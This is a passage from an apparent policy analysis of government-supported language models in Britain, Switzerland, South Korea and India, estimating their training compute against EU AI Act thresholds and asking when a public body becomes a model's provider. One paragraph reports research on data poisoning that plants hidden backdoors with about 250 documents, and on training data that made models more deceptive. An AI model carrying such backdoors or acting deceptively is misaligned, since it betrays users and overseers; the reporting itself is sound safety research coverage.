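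The researchers produced much of that Welsh by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to translate more than 30 million entries of Nvidia's English training data. Linguists at Bangor help check the translations, especially for features that AI tends to get wrong, such as the way a word's first consonant can change with the word before it. For example, *cath* (cat) becomes *nghath* after *fy* (my).

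The prime minister, Keir Starmer, praised the model as an example of what technology trained on Britain's best AI supercomputer could do for the public. That description is accurate but incomplete. The starting weights came from Nvidia and, as the larger model's name indicates, partly from Meta before that. The team also did some of the work on computers it reached through Nvidia's cloud platform. The position is much like the Polish ministry's with PLLuM, except that no ministry publishes the Welsh model.

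The same UCL group, led by Pontus Stenetorp, also trains multilingual models from scratch so that it can control everything they learn from. One of its research questions is how much language models generalise from their training text rather than memorise it. The group has used more than half a million GPU hours on this work, according to the University of Bristol. It began testing an early part of the machine in summer 2024. Gen AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* also credits the project with Caernarfon 3B, the first language model trained only on British computers, which outperformed models more than twice its size in English and three Celtic languages. These models and the Welsh one all come from UK-LLM, but the models trained from scratch were not built on any company's weights.

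The British government is sometimes a user itself. Its AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text online hoping developers will train on it. The researchers found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to install a hidden backdoor in a model, almost regardless of the model's size. The institute also supported Geodesic Research, which trained language models from scratch on invented stories about AI. Stories of deceptive AI made the models more deceptive, while a small share of positive stories (0.1% of the training data) had a strong opposite effect. Helping with the poisoning study, which involved training models, does not by itself make the institute a state developer, but it shows that a government can fund and host a machine and also do research on it.

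### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, a private London start-up that makes AI for writing software, is the clearest case of a company building its own product with the state's computing. In April 2026 the government chose it for the first group of companies in its £500 million Sovereign AI programme. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists six start-ups that received computing time in that round, while a seventh, Callosum, received the fund's first equity investment. Cosine got 500,000 GPU hours, slightly less than the UCL group has used on its multilingual research. The award also came with an option for the fund's investment arm to join Cosine's next funding round, which could give the state a stake in the company, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026).

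Cosine is using the time to train Lumen Sovereign, a coding model for banks, defence contractors and other organisations that can't send their data abroad. In June 2026 it announced a coalition of British institutions, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, that would help shape the model. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that the partners had signed memoranda of understanding, not purchase contracts.

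Cosine has not released the model. In early December 2026, Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* still described it as "planned", with early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. In June the company aimed to deploy it by the end of 2026, so the commercial launch has slipped a little.

It is somewhat unclear how British the finished model will be. The Next Web reported that Cosine would build it from scratch rather than adapt an open-source model. But in its own technical description, Cosine plans to "upcycle" a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture. Upcycling means enlarging an already trained model, typically by copying some of its specialised sub-networks, called experts, and continuing training so that the copies learn different things. Under the roadmap, the finished model would have one trillion parameters,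 of which about 49 billion act on any one token.

The technical description is probably closer to the truth. Cosine calls the main stage continual pre-training, which makes little sense without existing weights to continue from. The compute budget also suggests that Cosine is starting from existing weights, because Apertus and related Swiss research had more than 10 million GPU hours, at least 20 times what Cosine received. The roadmap doesn't name the starting model. Cosine built an earlier product, Lumen Outpost, on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, but Kimi is an unlikely base for Lumen Sovereign because it already has 384 experts, while the expected number in the roadmap is between 192 and 256 after expansion. If the starting weights come from abroad, the company's promise of a model with no foreign dependency at any stage will be hard to defend, even leaving aside the Nvidia chips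 in Bristol.

The safety requirements for Lumen seem to come mainly from its future customers. Coalition members are to help set its security and governance standards, and in July Cosine asked the public for views on the same subjects in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026). By contrast, the state's published conditions for computing awards, in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, mention no safety test that a model must pass. They list four criteria: strategic relevance to Britain, a path to growth, technical quality, and a real need for computing. Recipients also undergo due diligence and must obey applicable laws, including copyright law.

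### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, made the Swiss model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The project had no lender, and no outside company led it. CSCS contributed the computing time, and the ETH Board, the public body that oversees both universities, provided further funding. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner and offers the model to its business customers.

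The first version of Switzerland's Apertus model came out in 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The team used publicly available text from around the world, including some in Swiss German and Romansh, and so avoided the shortage of text that had held back PLLuM's from-scratch model.

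Apertus is also unusually open. Most developers who release a model's weights don't release their training data or methods. The Swiss team published the weights, data, training code and copies of the model saved during training, so that outsiders can trace how it was made. Before training, the team removed personal data and text from websites that had opted out of AI use, including those that opted out after the text was collected. EPFL presents these steps as the team's own design principles and doesn't mention the ETH Board attaching any safety condition to its funding. This doesn't establish whether the developers' published documents satisfy EU rules.

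Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, it builds on the first release and is not an entirely new model. It can interpret images and audio as well as text, and is better at reasoning and using software tools. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own systems. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' most advanced models.

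Apertus fits the definition of a state developer's model fairly well, since public institutions trained it and released it under their names. It fits less well than PLLuM because professors run the project and no ministry is named on the release. A rule that applies to whoever releases a model would cover a federal university, which a rule that applies to "the government" could easily leave out.

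### South Korea's contest and its planned frontier company

South Korea's government chose companies to train models and made them compete. It launched the contest in June 2025 with five teams and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Officials then eliminated teams in stages. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained in October 2026, and the government expected to name two finalists in February 2027. Each finalist is due to get 1,000 GPUs for all of 2027, or about 8.8 million GPU hours, which is more than 17 times Cosine's award.

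Even so, the frontier advanced faster than the teams did. The preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 convinced both officials and companies that the contest was too small to reach the frontier. The contest also stigmatized the companies that lost, as Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, admitted.

In October the government announced a second programme that would pool resources, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones. According to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 (*韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*, 2026), the government will choose a lead developer by competitive tender as early as February 2027, after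 a parliamentary budget vote in December, and work will start in March.

The legal structure of the frontier programme matters as much as its larger sum. In the contest, the government supplies resources and the companies keep their own businesses. In the frontier programme, it plans to buy shares so that the public can receive part of any profit, and officials are considering a special purpose company, a separate company set up for one project. Private partners must match the state's investment. If they match it won for won and both sides get shares on the same terms, the state will own half of the company. That would make the company state-controlled under Falcon's first licence, which counts ownership of at least half as control. A slightly smaller stake might not. Whether the government becomes a developer could therefore depend on a detail of the share structure that it had not settled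 when it announced the plan.

Critics have mainly questioned whether the country needs both programmes. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports the view of Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, that companies and public institutions would probably prefer the frontier model once it existed, leaving the contest's winners with little purpose. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered that the contest serves industry and public services, while the frontier programme would deal with cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems. His argument for separate programmes is reasonable, but it means that the model with the most dangerous potential uses will come from the programme in which the state has the largest financial interest. The conditions that officials have described concern performance, matching money and public returns,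 and neither Nam nor Lee (2026) reports a safety requirement.

### Chariot-1

India's government, like Korea's, selected teams to build models, but its IndiaAI Mission has no elimination rounds. Chariot Artificial Intelligence was among the first four teams. On 26 November 2026 S. Krishnan, the civil servant who had sought American assurances about the "kill switch", launched the company's Chariot-1 models. One is a language model and the other is a text-to-speech system for English and ten Indian languages. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Chariot trained both from scratch in India.

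Chariot's IndicShift method deals with the same problem that the Polish team had with its tokenizer. Indian languages use many scripts, and a model normally treats the same sound in two scripts as two unrelated symbols. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so that what the model learns from Hindi can help it with Bengali. Chariot reports that Indian text then takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and that performance on Indian languages improves by 5 to 8% for the same amount of computing. A second technique trains three sizes of the model together, for data centres, laptops and phones, and is reportedly 62% faster than training them separately. These figures come from a government statement about a company that the government supports, so they need outside testing. The statement, as IANS reports it, doesn't mention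 safety conditions.

### Whether lending a machine makes a government a developer

In most of these projects, the name on the release and control of the weights point away from the state:

| Model | Name on the release | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UK-LLM's Welsh model | UK-LLM, a university-led project | The project, which plans to share the model; the British company Nscale also serves it to developers |
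| Lumen Sovereign (unreleased) | Cosine | Cosine, though customers will be able to run copies on their own machines |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | Anyone who downloads them, under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence |
| South Korean contest models | The competing companies | The companies |
| South Korean frontier model (planned) | Undecided | Undecided, but possibly a company that the state part-owns |
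| Chariot-1 | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | Apparently Chariot |

A government does not become a model's developer merely by lending a supercomputer. TII trained Falcon models in Amazon's data centres, and it would be odd to call Amazon their developer. The people who train a model choose its data and decide what to reward in training and when the model is ready for release. Only they can document those choices accurately or change them, which is a good practical reason to place legal duties on them.

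The comparison with Amazon has limits, because Amazon rents computers to almost anyone who can pay. The British government picks companies that serve national goals, gives them free computing, and may end up as a shareholder. Tech.eu puts the value of Cosine's award at millions of pounds, and the company had raised only $8 million from investors. A state with this much influence over whether a model exists has some responsibility for it, even if it is not the developer. Putting every duty on the recipient is also risky, because a start-up may have neither the staff to test a trillion-parameter model thoroughly nor the money to pay for any harm, while the state that made the model possible has both.

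A government moves closer to being the developer when it commissions a model or takes ownership, rather than only lending resources. Sovereign AI has up to £100 million to buy new AI systems from small British companies, which keep their intellectual property. If a department used that money to order a model and released it under its own name, its position would be close to that of the Polish ministry. South Korea may take ownership in 2027.

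Even a state that only lends its supercomputers can stop a training run while it is happening, which few regulators can do. It can also set conditions by contract, without passing a law. Britain could require anyone who trains a model above a certain size on the Bristol supercomputer to report the computing used and let the AI Security Institute, which already uses the machine, test the model. So far the published conditions deal mostly with subsidies, security, export controls and copyright. Any safety condition would need to apply before the developer copies the weights elsewhere, because closing the developer's account afterwards would not remove the copy.

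## How much computing state models used, measured against legal thresholds

Most state models with published training figures fall between the two EU thresholds, above the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model and below the 10^25 FLOP at which the law presumes systemic risk. Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 comes closest to the upper threshold, at roughly three quarters of it. Developers rarely publish a FLOP total, so outsiders usually have to calculate it from the size of the model and its training text, or from the number of chips used and the hours they ran.

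### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula ignores the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, but these are usually a small share of the compute in a large model.

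The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips achieve. U is always well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Both formulas appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider may use either, or another method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

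Apertus is a good test of the two methods, because its developers published enough for both. The first formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3×10^24 FLOP, for the 2025 version of the larger model. EPFL's more detailed estimate is 6.74×10^24, or 7% higher. The main run took around 6 million GPU hours, over roughly three months according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The chips were GH200s, the same kind as in Bristol, with a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second each. At full speed they would have performed 2.1×10^25 operations in those GPU hours, so they must have averaged about 32% of their peak.

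Estimating Apertus's training compute from GPU hours alone requires guessing the chips' utilisation. A guess of 40% gives 8.5×10^24 FLOP. The Commission's worked examples use 50%, which gives 1.07×10^25 and would have put Apertus over the systemic-risk line. The estimate also depends on which hours are counted. EPFL's figure of 6 million excludes failures and downtime, and EPFL estimates that a realistic repeat would take 4,096 chips for 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU hours. Parameter and token counts, when a developer publishes them, are clearly better evidence than GPU hours.

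### What the published models come to

The table applies the first formula to models that a state developer trained from scratch. The token counts for the early Falcon models come from the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), and those for ALLaM from SDAIA's *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 1.5 | 6.3×10^22 |
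| ALLaM-7B | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2×10^23 |
| Falcon-40B | 40 | 1.0 | 2.4×10^23 |
| Falcon2-11B | 11 | at least 5.0 | at least 3.3×10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5, small | 8 | about 19.2 | 9.2×10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8×10^24 |
| Apertus 1.0, large | 70 | 15 | 6.3×10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5, large | 70 | about 17.2 | 7.2×10^24 |

Only Falcon-7B falls below 10^23. SDAIA's page is inconsistent about ALLaM, with one line giving a total of 4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion. Using the smaller number lowers the estimate to 1.7×10^23, which is still above the threshold.

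*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that TII, a state developer, trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Training used a little over a third of 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken 4,096 chips about three months at 40% utilisation. TII's researchers called it the largest openly documented training run at the time, a record it held briefly.

Judging by size alone, two newer models, TII's Falcon-H1-34B and HUMAIN's ALLaM 34B, almost certainly used between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A model with 34 billion parameters passes 10^23 after training on about 490 billion tokens, which is very few by current standards. It reaches 10^25 only after 49 trillion tokens, and the longest training run among the Commission's examples used 36 trillion. TII's later Arabic training of the Falcon model hardly changes its total, since 300 billion tokens added only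 about 6×10^22 FLOP.

For Apertus 1.5, EPFL continued training the earlier 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. It then trained the model to handle longer texts, in four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. Together these stages added about 9×10^23 FLOP. Adding this to EPFL's estimate for the first version gives a total of 7.7×10^24 FLOP, which excludes the later rounds of training on instructions and preferences. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, so the true figure could be 10^25.

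EPFL had planned to use twice as many tokens but stopped early to free the chips for its next Apertus project. The full run would have brought the total to about 8.5×10^24 operations. A successor could exceed the legal threshold without being much bigger. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed it after 17 trillion tokens, about as many as Apertus 1.5 was trained on.

These figures cover only Emirati, Saudi and Swiss models, so they don't show whether a Chinese state institute has trained a larger one.

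### What a public computer can train

When a state lends out a supercomputer, the hardware formula gives an upper limit on what anyone can train with it. At 40% utilisation, one GPU hour on Isambard-AI yields about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. All 5,448 GPUs would need about 13 hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, 54 days to reach 10^25 and 18 months to reach 10^26. At the 32% utilisation that the Swiss achieved, reaching 10^25 would take 68 days and reaching 10^26 would take 22 months.

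Few projects get the whole machine, however, so the size of the award matters more:

| Allocation | GPU hours | Compute at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, newcomer's maximum | 10,000 | 1.4×10^22 |
| Isambard-AI, smaller company's maximum | 20,000 | 2.8×10^22 |
| Isambard-AI, Cosine's award | 500,000 | 7.1×10^23 |
| Isambard-AI, largest science award | 1,000,000 | 1.4×10^24 |
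| South Korean finalist, all of 2027 | 8.8 million | 1.2×10^25, if its chips are no faster than Isambard-AI's |

It takes about 70,000 GPU hours to train a model with 10^23 floating-point operations, and about 7 million to reach the upper threshold of 10^25. The largest science award on the Bristol supercomputer provides a seventh of the hours needed to reach the upper threshold. British law doesn't cap training compute, but the size of the awards limits what any one project can train on the machine. Officials could raise that limit without consulting anyone outside government.

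The UK-LLM group's half a million computing hours would be enough to train a single model with about 7×10^23 FLOP, but the group used them for several models and experiments. Its Caernarfon 3B would have to be trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens to pass the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so it could fall on either side.

South Korea looks more likely to cross the upper threshold. A finalist in its contest could pass 10^25 by spending most of 2027 on a single model. The separate frontier programme is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. At the speed of the chips in Bristol, these would reach 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in under ten months. They are a later generation, so the real times should be shorter.

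### Mixture-of-experts models and synthetic data

The formula 6 × P × D assumes that every parameter acts on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model only some do, so P should be the number of active parameters. Cosine plans a Lumen Sovereign with one trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion act on any one token, so using the total would overstate its compute about twentyfold. Cosine's award would cover about 2.4 trillion tokens of training based on active parameters, but only 119 billion if all the parameters acted on every token.

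The two methods give very different estimates for Pleiades 2, the biological model that Prima Mente trained on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol reports that the model has 100 billion parameters, 80 trillion training tokens and access to one million GPU hours. The first formula gives 4.8×10^25 FLOP, almost five times the systemic-risk threshold. The second gives 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and even running the chips at peak speed for all one million GPU hours would yield only 3.6×10^24.

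The two results cannot both be right. Perhaps only a few of the parameters are active at a time, or 80 trillion is the size of the data collection and not the amount used to train the model. Prima Mente may also have used other computers. A regulator with only the university's description could not tell whether the model is above the threshold. In this case it may not matter, because the Commission's criterion covers models that can do a wide range of tasks and that generate language, or images or video from text. A model built to diagnose dementia from blood samples probably doesn't qualify, however much computing was used to train it.

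Synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, is harder to account for because the Commission defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it must count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded text counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100.

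Generating a token of training data takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only predicts and doesn't learn. Training on that token takes about six. If the model generating the text is the same size as the one being trained, and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce. Producing the data then takes more than three times as much computing as training on it.

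The exclusions are generous, though. Developers may leave out the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, test models and run failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, they may also leave out the training of the larger model. This is practical, since a Polish ministry cannot be expected to know how much computing DeepSeek used to train the model that generated some of PLLuM's training text. But it also lets a developer acquire some of a very large model's ability while counting almost none of the computing that produced it.

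### Who answers for an adapted model

Under the Commission's indicative rule, an organisation that adapts another's model becomes the provider of the adapted model if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that small modifications should not burden them with all the obligations.

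If the adapted model is the same size as the original, the parameters cancel out and the test becomes a comparison of tokens. The adapter becomes the provider if

D(added) ÷ D(original) > 1/3

PLLuM falls far below the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Kocoń and colleagues trained one version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on their full Polish collection of 140 billion tokens, or 180 billion by their other count, which took between 5.9×10^22 and 7.6×10^22 FLOP. They trained another version, the starting point for the released Llama-PLLuM-70B-base, on only the 30 billion tokens with open licences, which took about 1.3×10^22 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the full Polish collection is about 1% of that amount.

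The result changes if the adapter does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22), or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. Training on the full Polish collection would exceed the lower threshold. An adapter that knows less about its starting model is therefore more likely to become the provider, so a ministry has a good reason to choose a well-documented model. Llama's size and token count are public, so the substitute threshold shouldn't apply to PLLuM.

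Yet the Polish digital ministry, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, named itself as the provider of three second-generation PLLuM models. Its form gives the amount of training text only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that means anywhere from 7×10^19 to 7×10^23 FLOP, which is too wide a range for the one-third test. Given how little Polish text there is, the true figure is probably well under a third, so the rule alone would probably not have made the ministry a provider.

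UK-LLM's Welsh model is probably below the threshold too. If each of its 30 million translated entries were 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, training the 49-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 9×10^21 FLOP, well under even the substitute threshold. If so, the Welsh project would not become a provider, and Nvidia would remain responsible for the underlying model.

The one-third rule may not be the right test for humain-m3. The Commission applies it to downstream modifiers, who are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf, but MiniMax made both the original M3 and the Arabic version. In one of the Commission's other examples, an organisation that has another develop a model for it, and then places the model on the market itself, is the provider regardless of how much computing the work took. This example seems to fit HUMAIN better, if HUMAIN releases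 the weights in the EU under its own name.

If the one-third ratio were applied, the result would depend on how much text M3 had already been trained on. Middle East AI News reports more than one trillion tokens of Arabic training, which would be over a third only if the original had been trained on roughly three trillion tokens or less. Large models are usually trained on several times that. The total compute is also uncertain. If a tenth of humain-m3's 428 billion parameters are active at a time, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 39 trillion tokens, including those MiniMax used for M3. That is a lot of text but a feasible amount, so a state-owned company may already have released a model near or above that threshold.

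When a developer adapts an existing model, the compute used to train the original counts toward the new model's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the one-third rule is based only on the compute the adapter added. Suppose a ministry took Apertus 1.5, trained with 7.7×10^24, and trained it further with 2.4×10^24. The total would be 1.01×10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the ministry would have added only 31% of the original compute, so it would not ordinarily become the provider, and EPFL's own model would still be below the threshold. The Commission could close this gap by finding that the change was significant anyway. The gap exists only for original models above 7.5×10^24, which include Apertus 1.5.

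### Whether compute still tracks capability

Critics of fixed compute thresholds object that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. A government might then stay below 10^25 operations and still build a model that only the largest companies could have built when legislators chose that number. The Commission concedes part of this, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

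The state models offer some evidence for the objection. In SDAIA's own tests, ALLaM-7B scored 69.2 on a set of exam questions written in Arabic, against 66.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which almost certainly took far more computing to train. On the English counterpart, ALLaM scored 63.7 and GPT-4o scored 82.9. A developer that concentrates on one field can therefore match a much larger model there while remaining well behind it elsewhere. Concentrating on Arabic is harmless, but a government could concentrate on cyberattacks in the same way, and South Korea is already training its sovereign models further on security data.

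The legal thresholds also don't count the computing done when a model is used. Apertus 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On a test of college-level questions about images, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 52.2% with thinking and 39.8% without it. The 70-billion-parameter version, which took about eight times as much training compute, scored 44.2% without thinking. On this test, the thinking mode raised the small model's score by more than the larger model's advantage without thinking. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because EPFL's table has no result for the large one with thinking switched on, and the large one was also trained on less image data.

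Compute is still a useful measure, because models trained on more of it tend to be more capable across the board, and capability matters for misuse. EPFL makes only modest claims for the safety training of its models, and says that malicious use is limited mainly by their limited capability. This is a realistic position for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. But it also means that the developer's next open release will be less safe if the model is much more capable.

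The opposite complaint is that the threshold now catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a number based on the technology of 2023. Both complaints can be true. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, while better methods allow models below it to gain dangerous abilities. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

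Defenders of the thresholds reply that the law lets the Commission change them. It has already raised the lower one, from 10^22 in the draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final version, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick. The Commission did so after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative, since academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The change took about three months and moved Falcon-7B from above the threshold to below it.

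The upper threshold is harder to change because it is in the Act itself. The Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to amend it or add benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the version of the law in force in late July 2026, which still had the original 10^25 nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

Designation is the more promising way to cover small but capable models. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced, though its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. A future Apertus model that crossed the threshold but remained well behind the leading companies' models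 might succeed with that argument.

The compute threshold gives advance warning that designation cannot easily replace. A developer knows before training starts roughly how many operations it will need, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold. Designation depends on what a model can do, so someone has to test the model or at least make a convincing forecast of its abilities. Any competent laboratory can download the weights of Falcon, PLLuM or Apertus and test them. If a ministry keeps a model on its own servers, the Commission would have to learn what the model can do from the ministry or the model's users.

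## When EU law counts a public body as a provider

The EU's AI Act applies to governments that release foundation models as well as to companies. A public body is the provider of a general-purpose AI model if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A government that gives its model away can argue that it is not a provider, because the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". It is unclear whether a ministry's free upload counts as commercial activity.

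### Who can be a provider

The definition of a provider in *Article 3* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, covers any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". That is broad enough to cover every state developer discussed so far. TII and HUMAIN are companies and therefore legal persons, the Polish digital ministry is a public authority, and a consortium that is not a legal person could be an "other body". According to *Recital 23* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act should also apply to EU institutions that provide or use AI systems.

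Anyone who places a model on the EU market can be its provider, wherever they are based, so TII in Abu Dhabi and EPFL in Lausanne are in the same position as a company in Paris.

A public body that commissions a model counts as its provider, but one that only hosts a model does not. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model's weights to a repository such as Hugging Face remains the provider.

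It can be hard to tell on whose behalf a developer trained a model. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions about the Act that the organisation training a model may not be the one in charge, and that contracts are part of the evidence. This helps Britain, because the clauses on users' research in the Isambard-AI grant agreement are good evidence that Cosine is training Lumen Sovereign on its own behalf.

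Consortia are harder to classify. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then places it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it may decide that the consortium itself is. This problem does not arise for PLLuM, because the ministry owns the results and publishes the models. If the consortium had published the second generation itself, the provider would probably have been NASK, which led the consortium. The provider of Apertus is less clear, because EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre are all named on the release. A consortium may have no staff or assets of its own, so partners in a joint state project would do well to agree in advance which of them is the provider.

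A government can avoid the role by leaving the release to companies, as South Korea does in its contest.

### What a provider has to do

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

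Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act lifts some of these duties for models under a free and open-source licence, as the European Commission explains in a separate set of answers:

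| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
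| Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Under the one-third rule, an organisation that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it does a large amount of extra training. Its duties are then lighter, because it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. A ministry that became a provider by adapting Llama, for example, would not have to explain how Meta trained the original model.

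Some of the duties are more awkward for a government than for a company. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the AI Office can ask to see it. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission counts theft of the weights and serious cyberattacks as reportable incidents. A foreign government whose state laboratory had placed such a model on the EU market would therefore have to tell the Commission about break-ins to its systems, which few governments would do willingly.

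Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission has accepted as adequate. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain what it does instead, and can expect more requests for information.

### Whether a free upload is a commercial activity

To count as a provider, a public body must place its model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Act explicitly includes free supply. That makes sense for companies, which often give a model away to attract customers for something else. It is less clear how the rule applies to a ministry with nothing else to sell.

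The Commission's guidelines list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and make no exception for public bodies. Its answers to common questions are more cautious and say only that an open-source release "can constitute" a placing on the market. In any case, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules, for general guidance on placing products on the market. The Blue Guide describes a commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can engage in commercial activity, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the organisation's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count.

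A ministry could argue that publishing a model is a public service, like publishing maps or statistics. It could add that the words "commercial activity" must exclude something, because legislators could have left them out if every upload counted, regardless of who made it or why.

The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but this does not settle whether the Act covers a ministry's free models. The definition also applies to finished AI systems, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting benefit claims, and an authority can become the provider of a system just by putting it into service for its own use. The mention of public authorities would therefore still have a purpose even if the ministry's free models fell outside the Act.

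Another reply relies on the open-source exemption, which covers models that anyone may use without paying. If free models were never on the market, their providers would have no duties and need no exemption. This shows that a free release can be commercial, but not that every free release is. Many free models come from companies with commercial aims, and those models would need the exemption even if other free releases were not commercial.

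The purpose of the rules is a better reason to include ministries. A start-up that builds a medical assistant on a model needs to know the model's limits, whether a state or a company developed it. Authors likewise need to know whether their books are in the training data. Neither need depends on whether the developer hoped to make money.

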